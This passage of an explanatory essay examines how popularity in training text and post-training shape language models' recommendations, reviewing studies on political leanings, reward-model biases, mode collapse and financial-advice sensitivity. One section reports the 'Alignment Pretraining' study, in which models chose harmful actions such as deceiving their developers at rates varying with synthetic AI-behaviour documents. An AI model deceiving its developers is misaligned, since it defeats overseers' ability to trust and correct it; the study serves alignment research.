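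Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. As a check, the researchers counted pages from news outlets with a known leaning, and 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. This check is limited because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and they counted only pages that the classifier had already marked as politically slanted.

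They then calculated each dataset's stance score on eight policy issues, which is positive when more documents support a policy than oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. That is a majority of 3.9 to 1, almost the same as in the retailer's example. The researchers' counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile give these scores:

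| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy, such as budget cuts | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy, such as deregulation | −0.49 | −0.47 |

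The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. The models generally supported the first four policies and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. Pythia was the main exception, as it slightly tended to support restrictive migration policy. Most models, like most of the datasets, had only a weak stance on law and order.

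Across the eight issues, the Olmo 3 base model's scores correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. After preference tuning, the correlation with the preference data was 0.93, and it was the same for the final Instruct model. Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66 and wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers. These correlations averaged 0.88.

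Political documents made up an average of 2.46 percent of the later training data, compared with 5.4 percent of the pretraining data, but they were more one-sided. Stances were significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and in the preference data on three. Still, the Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though less strongly, partly because base models often fail to follow instructions about how to answer.

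This suggests that the leanings begin in pretraining. It is harder to tell how much the later stages added, because their data pushed in the same direction and only Olmo 3 had data available for every stage.

### How much the correlations prove

With only eight issues, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. Five of the seven correlations in the average come from the Olmo 3 family, and giving each family equal weight lowers the average from 0.88 to 0.82.

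A bigger problem is that the pretraining datasets closely resemble one another. Their scores have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, and RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. If a model's scores have a correlation *a* with one dataset, and that dataset has a correlation *b* with another, then the model's correlation with the second dataset must lie within:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

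For Falcon, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.997, so its correlation with the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon matches another model's training data about as well as its own, so the match can't show that Falcon follows its own corpus. It could equally reflect opinions common to most English text on the web.

The correlation also doesn't show whether models exaggerate the leanings in the text. If a model's score on every issue were half as strong as the text's, or up to twice as strong where the scale allows, the correlation would still be 1. So the results don't provide an estimate of *w*. The study is also observational, so the researchers describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

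Xu and colleagues had more data points, with 32 Supreme Court cases. Two versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, their own pretraining data. These correlations are highly significant but leave more than half of the variation between cases unexplained. Most models had no significant correlation with surveyed public opinion. GPT-4o and the two Olmo models were significantly closer to three of the training datasets than to the people surveyed. This is evidence that the models weren't simply reflecting what most Americans think.

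But six of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, correlated significantly with the same three datasets, although the training data for GPT-4o and Gemma is unknown. This is the same problem as with Falcon. The two studies' results also conflict on post-training data, with which Xu's team found no significant correlation and Ceron's found a very strong one. The teams tested different models on different questions, and either difference could explain the conflict.

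### Frequent names

Researchers can count names far more reliably than opinions. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* used an index of all 7.4 trillion tokens in Olmo's training data to count mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. The researchers chose the 200 least frequent and 200 most frequent names from a random sample of each type. They then asked two Olmo models which name in each pair was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings.

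The rankings' average rank correlation with the exposure counts was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. Wikipedia page views correlated with the same counts at 0.76. The main results don't include a correlation between the rankings and page views, so they don't directly test whether the rankings follow exposure more closely than they follow page views.

Choosing the rarest and most common names also makes the correlations look stronger, because even a crude sense of fame can tell the two groups apart. Within each group, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51 for the common names and 0.28 and 0.31 for the rare names.

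More importantly, the researchers asked what was popular, not what to recommend, so relying on fame was the right way to answer.

### Experiments that change the text

Some researchers have tested causation directly by altering the training text. An early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of partisan news and social media, and the models' political leanings shifted. Training on text from after January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump first took office, generally moved them further from the center than training on earlier text.

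Waight and colleagues separated the effect of endorsement from that of topic. They continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, each on a different collection: news scripted by the Chinese government, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. Each copy then received standard English post-training and answered 144 questions about Chinese politics.

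After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. All three collections increased favorability, but the scripted news increased it the most. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web text answered that it is.

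The two news collections covered similar topics, so the difference between them probably came from what the articles said about the government, not how often they mentioned it. Scripted articles also repeat official phrases, which may have made them easier to learn. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. Articles added at the end of training, to a model that knew little Chinese, may have more influence than the same articles scattered through a full pretraining run.

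The study also shows that a position can be common in text without being common among people. In CulturaX, an open training dataset, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. For documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The leanings a model learned from these documents would partly reflect how much the government had published.

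Synthetic documents let researchers choose exactly what a model reads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses them to teach a model compassion for animals, and tests whether this value generalizes better than when a model learns it from example conversations. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the conversations only about 0.19 million.

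Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. In some versions, about 1 percent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving its developers.

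| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

This is close to the retraining experiment needed for a decisive test of popularity, and it shows that a small change in pretraining text can cause a large change in choices. But the number of documents alone doesn't determine the size of the effect. The documents about good behavior shifted choices in the covered scenarios by 2.1 in log-odds, while a similar quantity about bad behavior shifted them by only 0.2.

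One possible reason is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more changes the ratio of bad to good examples less than adding stories about well-behaved AI does. But if bad behavior were much more common in the text, a model that only matched frequencies should have chosen the harmful action far more than 45 percent of the time. The synthetic documents also explained why the AI rejected the other action, so the model may have learned from the reasons as well as the choices.

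The researchers then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt encouraging good behavior, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version. The version trained on documents about misbehaving AI had chosen the harmful action more often than the ordinary version before this tuning, but chose it less often afterward.

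## What preference tuning adds, sharpens or removes

A base model that matches its training text will recommend the premium brand about as often as people who write about retail do. The later stages of training, called *post-training*, can strengthen this leaning, remove it, or add one that the web text didn't contain.

### How comparisons become a reward

Suppose a rater reads two replies to the retailer's question and picks the one that recommends cutting costs. A reward model learns from many such choices by giving every reply a number, its reward. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two rewards predicts which reply a rater will pick:

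probability of preferring reply 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of reply 2 − reward of reply 1))

The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two replies with equal rewards, and that they will prefer the higher-scoring reply by 3 to 1 when the rewards differ by 1.10. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under its predictions.

The developer then tunes the language model to produce replies with high rewards. Pursuing reward alone would be risky, because the reward model makes mistakes and the language model could settle on odd replies that happen to score well. So the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

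objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(tuned probability ÷ starting probability) over the tuned model's replies. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate. The solution is:

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

With only two options, the objective peaks where a small shift toward the premium brand would gain exactly as much reward as it costs in distance. That happens when:

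log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + (reward of premium − reward of cost-cutting) ÷ β

Tuning therefore adds one more term to the retailer's formula. In the running example, once the model has the owner's facts, it starts at odds of 4 to 3 for the premium brand, a probability of 57 percent. If raters who read the case prefer the cost-cutting reply by 3 to 1 and β is 1, the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability falls to 31 percent. If β is 0.5 instead, it falls to 13 percent. If raters are evenly split, the rewards are equal and the odds stay at 4 to 3.

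Preference tuning can thus remove a popular leaning, but only if raters notice that the popular advice doesn't suit the case. Real training only approximates this solution. Some developers use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which aims at the same solution but skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

### Typicality bias

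Raters may not judge quality alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they also favor familiar-sounding text, a tendency called *typicality bias*. A base model gives familiar text a high probability, so the researchers use that probability as a measure of familiarity:

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The weight α says how much familiarity counts. When this reward goes into the tuning formula, the familiarity term becomes the starting probability raised to the power α/β, which multiplies the starting probability already there:

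tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, so replies that were already likely become more likely. If several replies are equally good, the quality term cancels and their relative probabilities depend only on familiarity. This can easily happen with contested tradeoffs, because a rater often can't tell which of two sensible recommendations is better.

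To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

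Some of α could be a reasonable preference for better writing rather than a bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, completeness and relevance, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one.

α also can't be put directly into the exponent for a long reply, because the researchers measured average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for replies of equal length *L* is 1 + α/(β*L*). With α = 0.57, an assumed β of 0.1 and replies of 300 tokens, the exponent is only 1.02. The bias would then hardly affect which strategy a long reply recommends, unless recommending one strategy also made the wording of the whole reply more familiar.

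Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked tuned models to name a US state, and the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states along with their probabilities, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open training corpus. The model had evidently retained these frequencies but exaggerated them when simply asked to name a state. Naming a state doesn't endorse it, though, so this doesn't show that the same thing happens with advice.

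### Familiar for this case, or familiar in general

Typicality bias could affect the retailer in two different ways. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They assume that α/β is 1, that the recommendation is a single token, and that raters consider both recommendations equally good.

Raters might reward what is typical given the case. They would then favor a reply that recommends low prices to a discount chain with price-conscious customers, because that is the usual advice to such a chain. With an exponent of 2, the model's odds of 4 to 3 in favor of the premium brand become 16 to 9, so it recommends that brand 64 percent of the time.

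Raters might instead reward advice that sounds familiar, regardless of the case. They may have read so much about building a brand that the premium recommendation sounds wise to them whoever receives it. The familiarity bonus would then match the 4-to-1 majority on the bare question, raising the odds for the premium brand from 4:3 to 16:3, or 84 percent.

| Owner's facts | Premium brand before tuning | After tuning, if raters reward what is typical given the case | After tuning, if raters reward what sounds familiar regardless |
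|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Favor cost-cutting 3 to 1 | 57% | 64% | 84% |
| Favor cost-cutting 5 to 1 | 44% | 39% | 76% |
| Favor cost-cutting 20 to 1 | 17% | 4% | 44% |

Rewarding answers that are typical given the case has the same effect as halving the temperature, which puts the leading option further ahead. If an owner's facts favored cost-cutting by 5 to 1, the model would recommend it more often after tuning than before. Popularity gains weight relative to fit only when tuning rewards what sounds familiar regardless of the case. This raises *w* from 1 to 2 and leaves the weight of the facts unchanged, so the facts must now favor cost-cutting by more than 16 to 1, instead of 4 to 1, before the model will usually recommend it.

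The two columns are the same for the question without details, so a researcher who tested models only on such questions would find the same increase in confidence either way. They couldn't tell whether tuning had made the model worse at advising particular owners.

Zhang and colleagues' formula and their HelpSteer estimate both use the probability of a reply given its prompt, which corresponds to rewarding replies that are typical for the case. But the psychological effects they cite to explain the bias don't depend on whether an idea suits the retailer in question. People come to like what they encounter often (the *mere-exposure effect*), and what comes to mind easily seems more likely to be true (the *availability heuristic*). So raters could plausibly prefer advice that is familiar in general, but the estimate of α isn't evidence that they do. A direct test would compute each reply's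 probability with the details of the case removed, and check whether it still predicted raters' choices among replies that suit the case equally well.

### What a reward model brings from its own pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on raters' comparisons, so its scores can reflect leanings from that model as well as the raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and its negative counterpart, and had it score every word in its vocabulary as the answer.

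They then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classed as either agency or communion words. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The effect size was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

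Different developers had trained these reward models on different comparisons, which could have caused the gap. So the researchers trained their own from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed over the first third and then stopped narrowing. Mostly removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and that still didn't close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

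The controlled runs started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so they don't by themselves show that the gap comes from pretraining. But the same split appeared in the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions.

A pretrained leaning can therefore reach the final model both through the starting probabilities and through the reward. If a reward model scores a reply higher because its base model gave that reply a high probability, the effect on the tuning formula is the same as that of typicality bias, even if the raters had no such bias. If the reward model comes from a different model family than the model being tuned, it can introduce that family's leaning.

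These leanings don't necessarily reflect popular opinion. Christian and colleagues didn't count endorsements in either model family's training text. If both families had simply absorbed the most widespread values on the web, they should have resembled each other more closely. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are also very different from a recommendation to a business.

### Do different models give the same answers?

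If many developers train on similar web text and then sharpen the result, their models should converge on the same replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 replies per request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 models. They compared replies using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

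Replies from a single model were repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. A retailer who consulted several chatbots for independent opinions might get much the same answer from each.

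*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity scores make convergence look stronger than it is. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer's team paired replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, the share above 0.8 was 61.2 percent under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

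The original study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of replies, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer's team had a model label the metaphors and found only one dominant idea. Of the 43 models' responses, 90.2 percent used a river, 3.3 percent used weaving, and the rest used dozens of rarer comparisons.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Models could be exaggerating its popularity or reproducing it accurately, and neither team collected the human answers needed to tell which. Likewise, if 90 percent of models' replies recommended a premium brand, that could match a 90 percent majority among people or exaggerate a 60 percent one.

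Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models score replies that people consider equally good. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each reply or pair of replies, and compared these judgments with scores from six reward models, 56 language models and four models prompted to act as judges. The scores matched the human averages less closely when the replies were similar in quality and when people disagreed.

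If a reward model gives different scores to equally good replies, tuning will shift the model toward the higher-scoring one. With β at 0.1, an undeserved reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies that reply's odds over the other by exp(2), or about 7.4. A tuned model could acquire a firm opinion this way on a question that divides its raters.

The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Replies with nearly equal human ratings leave little variation to predict, so the correlation would fall even if the reward model were just as accurate. The result also doesn't show which replies got the undeserved advantage. It could go to the popular recommendation, the longer one or the more polite one.

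### What changes between the base model and the tuned model

To find out which stage of training made models alike, researchers compare base models with their post-trained versions, since finished models alone can't show this. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) made this comparison for eight open model families in *Narrowing the Horizon*, using the contested policy question of how to address climate change. They wrote 64 versions of a prompt asking for the best or most promising approach in one sentence, collected 50 replies to each version from every model, and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics.

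Post-training made the replies less varied, and larger post-trained models gave less varied replies than smaller ones. After post-training, replies proposed renewable energy much more often, and nuclear energy, alternative economic systems and social or political approaches less often. In one example, the base model's reply called for a social and environmental transformation of society, while the post-trained version's reply recommended renewable energy with carbon capture.

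The paper reports a log-odds ratio of 3.8 for renewable energy, which means the odds of it appearing are about 45 times higher after post-training. The paper describes this as almost 50 times more likely, which overstates the change because odds are not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 percent of replies, the same ratio would raise that to 92 percent, or 4.6 times as often. The paper also compares large post-trained models with small base models, so part of the increase may come from model size.

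Large post-trained models differed from small base models in a similar way on poverty and homelessness. Their odds of mentioning universal basic income were about 27 times as high, and their odds of mentioning landlord reform were about a twentieth as high.

This study is the closest of these to the retailer's problem, because it concerns recommendations rather than stories or slogans. But it doesn't establish that post-training promotes whatever was most popular. If post-training sharpened the base model's preferences, topics common in that model's replies would gain and rare ones would lose. The log-odds ratios measure how much each topic changed, but don't relate that change to how common the topic was at the start. Some of the change may also come from better instruction following, since the prompts asked for something concrete in a single sentence, and a short reply about solar power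 leaves no room for economic reform.

Nuclear energy is an exception. Post-training suppressed it in the open models, but it appeared much more often in replies from four newer or commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano. Web opinion has probably not changed enough to explain the difference, which suggests that developers' later training choices also matter.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, 2026) show that training can make a model's answers less varied even when it uses no comparisons between replies. They asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes to write stories, then measured variety in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Variety increased with model size among base models but generally decreased with size among post-trained models.

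To find out why, they ran supervised fine-tuning themselves, training models on example replies alone. The more closely a model fitted the examples, the less varied its stories became, and adding more examples reduced variety further. This is probably because the examples covered a narrow range of ideas, which larger models learn more precisely. When the researchers trained a model so that fine-tuning could change how it wrote but not its choice of subject, its stories regained about 85 percent of the lost variety. This fine-tuning involved no raters, so typicality bias in comparisons can't fully explain narrow answers.

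Post-training can make a model choose one option almost every time when it should choose each equally often. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests of this kind in which more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. On some questions the favored option led by more than 14 in log-odds, or over a million to one. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following. A lopsided result on a forced choice therefore doesn't imply a lopsided majority in the training text. A model might recommend the premium brand in 94 of 100 trials even though writers were evenly divided.

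### Evidence that tuning need not narrow answers or tastes

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that models' answers can be too uniform or too varied compared with people's. They measured the probability that two independent answers from a model to the same question match, and divided it by the same probability for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

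Suppose the right target for the retailer is the 80/20 split among writers. Two answers from that split agree 68 percent of the time. If a model recommends the premium brand 94 percent of the time, two of its answers agree 89 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.31 (89/68). A model that picks at random has a ratio of 0.74 (50/68).

Before fine-tuning, three of the four small post-trained models tested gave answers that were too uniform on questions from three large social surveys, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, where 1 matches human variety. On programming problems, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some produced more varied solutions than human programmers did. Fine-tuning on enough real survey answers or human-written programs brought the ratios close to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

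In their mathematical analysis, errors can make a model either too uniform or too varied. Random variation between training runs and the size of the model's systematic error both make it more uniform on average. But if the systematic error gives too little probability to common answers, its direction can outweigh both effects and leave the model too varied. As the model's predictions approach the human distribution, the gap in variety between the model and people must shrink toward zero.

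This result differs from that of Springer and colleagues, who found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, because the data differ. Survey answers from thousands of people contain the public's disagreements, so a model that learns them well will reproduce those disagreements. A model trained on a narrow set of model replies will learn that narrowness just as well. Preference tuning differs from both because it trains the model to earn high reward, not to match a set of answers. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, typicality bias would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

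The ratio also measures only how varied the advice is. A model that recommended cost-cutting 80 percent of the time would match the writers' ratio while giving the opposite advice.

If post-training teaches a model to prefer typical text, and developers then use that model in place of human raters to judge the next model's replies, the bias could grow with each generation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether post-training produces this preference in two open families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from each training stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

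The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the post-trained OLMo-2 models' stories had 7.0 to 9.2 percent lower surprisal per token than the OLMo-2 base model's. The corresponding drop for the post-trained Zephyr models was 24 to 25 percent. Nearly all of this change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before DPO, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that training on example replies can cause the narrowing.

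Post-training hardly changed how much the model judges favored predictable stories. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories in both orders, and the researchers adjusted for length. When asked which story was better, no post-trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. Because the study used only ten writing prompts, it can't exclude a small effect, with an upper bound of about 2.7 points for an average pair. Training had clearer side effects. It made judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories, and when asked which of two texts was more creative, one Zephyr judge preferred scrambled words to the original story 87 percent of the time.

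This is evidence against the idea that post-training makes a model reward typical text in general. It doesn't contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns human raters. A model may also judge business advice differently from short fiction.

### Raters' norms and developers' choices

Some leanings in tuned models come from the raters' own standards, not from how often people endorsed a position on the web. Raters asked to choose the more helpful reply must decide what "helpful" means, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one person may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Raters who value support might reward a reply that encourages the retailer's hope of building a premium brand, while those who want something actionable might prefer a list of prices to cut on Monday. The tuned model would lean differently in each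 case, even with the same web text.

Some ratings may not express a real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who gave inconsistent answers in two datasets of human judgments about AI. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These raters had pushed the ratings in a consistent direction, whereas random answers would mostly have added noise. The figures come from judgments about harm and don't carry over to business advice, but a reward model could learn from equally unsteady opinions there.

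Developers also choose the example replies. In a well-documented case from fiction, models use character names such as Elara and Elias far more often than human writers do. These names are rare in ordinary text, so their frequency there can't explain the preference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring pattern, stories about an Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. A few thousand example replies praising premium brands could presumably have a similar effect on advice. Example replies can also reinforce a leaning from the web, as the politically one-sided fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 may have done.

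Finally, a developer can set a policy, such as the constitution that Anthropic uses in training Claude. Suppose a company wants its model to be careful with people's money, so its raters reward advice that requires less investment. If this reward multiplies the odds of cost-cutting by 4, the retailer's odds of 4 to 3 for the premium brand become 1 to 3, or 25 percent. A model that ignored popularity would give the same answer, because the policy happens to cancel the 4-to-1 majority. Changing this owner's facts would not reveal the coincidence, since the two models would agree on every version of the case. They would differ on a question where most writers already favored the cheaper option, such as whether to lease a modest shop or buy a grand one. There, the policy would add to the majority's influence.

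## How much the details of a case change the advice

A model that starts at odds of 4 to 1 for the premium brand can still advise the retailer well if it gives the facts about the stores enough weight to overturn those odds. How much harm a popularity prior does therefore depends on how strongly models respond to the details users supply. Much of the evidence comes from financial advice, where researchers can describe a client in a few lines and record the percentage of savings the model recommends putting in stocks.

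### Testing sensitivity without a right answer

Good financial advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a client, so researchers can't simply mark a model's answer right or wrong. They can instead change one detail of the case and see whether the recommendation changes. If a model recommends the same portfolio to a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who are otherwise identical, age has no effect on its advice.

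Reading replies one at a time would miss this, because generic advice often looks sensible until the reader knows who asked. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes two cases in which advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the evaluator knew nothing about the user, but only 2 to 3 when the evaluator knew the user's circumstances.

Real clients also make a poor test because their circumstances are correlated. Older people tend to have more savings and less time before they need the money, so a researcher couldn't tell whether a model was responding to age, savings or time. Invented profiles solve this problem. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a full factorial design, which includes every possible combination of a freelancer's attributes, so the attributes are uncorrelated. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) instead assigns seven reputation attributes at random to each of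 five hotels and has a model pick one. Over thousands of trials, random assignment shows how much each attribute changes a hotel's chance of being picked.

A model's answer about which fact mattered most is unreliable, although asking for one would be easier. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a simple formula fitted to models' choices predicted their new choices much better than it predicted the attributes identified as decisive in their self-reports.

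By varying the facts of a case, a researcher can measure how much weight the evidence has in the retailer's formula, but not how large the popularity prior is, because the prior cancels out when two answers are compared.

### What determines a recommended portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, time frame and other characteristics. They used *Latin hypercube sampling*, which covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping them nearly unrelated, so income, for example, had almost no correlation with age.

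Four OpenAI models advised every client: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, called Mini and Nano. Each built a portfolio from the same 20 products, which ranged from savings accounts and government bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency.

Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class they fitted a *surrogate model*, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's profile. The surrogate gives each input an importance, and dividing by the total turns these into shares that add up to 1. *Feature concentration* is the sum of the squared shares:

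concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

If a single input has all the importance, the index is 1² = 1. If five inputs matter equally, each has a share of 0.2 and the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so the index is 0.65 when one input has 80 percent of the importance and four others have 5 percent each.

GPT-4o's index for stocks was 0.78. Nearly all of that came from the client's self-reported risk tolerance, which had 88.2 percent of the importance (0.882² is 0.778). Ross and Lo call this *heuristic collapse*, meaning that a decision with many relevant factors comes to depend on very few. The surrogate explained 88 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's stock allocations, so it approximated the model's behavior closely.

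| Model | Risk tolerance's share for stocks | Risk tolerance's share for bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% |

The paper reports that risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight across most models. For stocks and bonds, that range fits only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini spread the weight more widely. When GPT-5.4 decided how much cash a client should hold, the client's liquid assets mattered most, with 29.8 percent of the weight.

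These shares measure relative importance, not the size of the effect. A model that gives almost everyone the same portfolio but adds two percentage points of stocks for adventurous clients could have an index near 1, and so could a model that adds 80 points.

### When one fact should decide

Relying on one fact can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client had an education goal accounted for 83.8 percent of the importance in GPT-4o's surrogate. The product list included a college savings plan, which is of little use to someone with no education to pay for, so a human adviser would probably rely on the same fact.

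The case against the models is stronger for stocks. Ross and Lo point out that financial suitability standards require advisers to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. Someone with large debts who will need the money in three years may be willing to take risks but unable to recover from a crash. A model that bases its advice almost entirely on willingness could recommend the same stocks to this person as to a wealthy 30-year-old.

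Popularity might explain this behavior. "Aggressive clients get stocks and conservative clients get bonds" is a simple rule that may be common in online advice, and a model could have learned it there. Following a popular rule would differ from having a popularity prior, because the model would give different clients very different portfolios while ignoring any facts the rule leaves out. For the retailer, a similar rule might be to build a premium brand whenever the owner sounds ambitious. Ross and Lo didn't measure how common any rule was in training text, so their results show which facts mattered but not why.

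### What web search changed

Ross and Lo also repeated the test with web search. They had to require it, because the model almost never searched when search was optional. Search made portfolios more diversified for all four models, though only slightly for GPT-5.4.

It also made three of the four models' portfolios more alike across clients. Ross and Lo measured the similarity of every pair of clients' portfolios by adding up the smaller of the two allocations to each product and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Identical portfolios have a similarity of 1. If one portfolio has 60 percent in stocks and 40 percent in bonds, and another has the reverse, their similarity is (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 60), or 0.67.

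| Model | Average similarity without search | Change with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | +0.04 |
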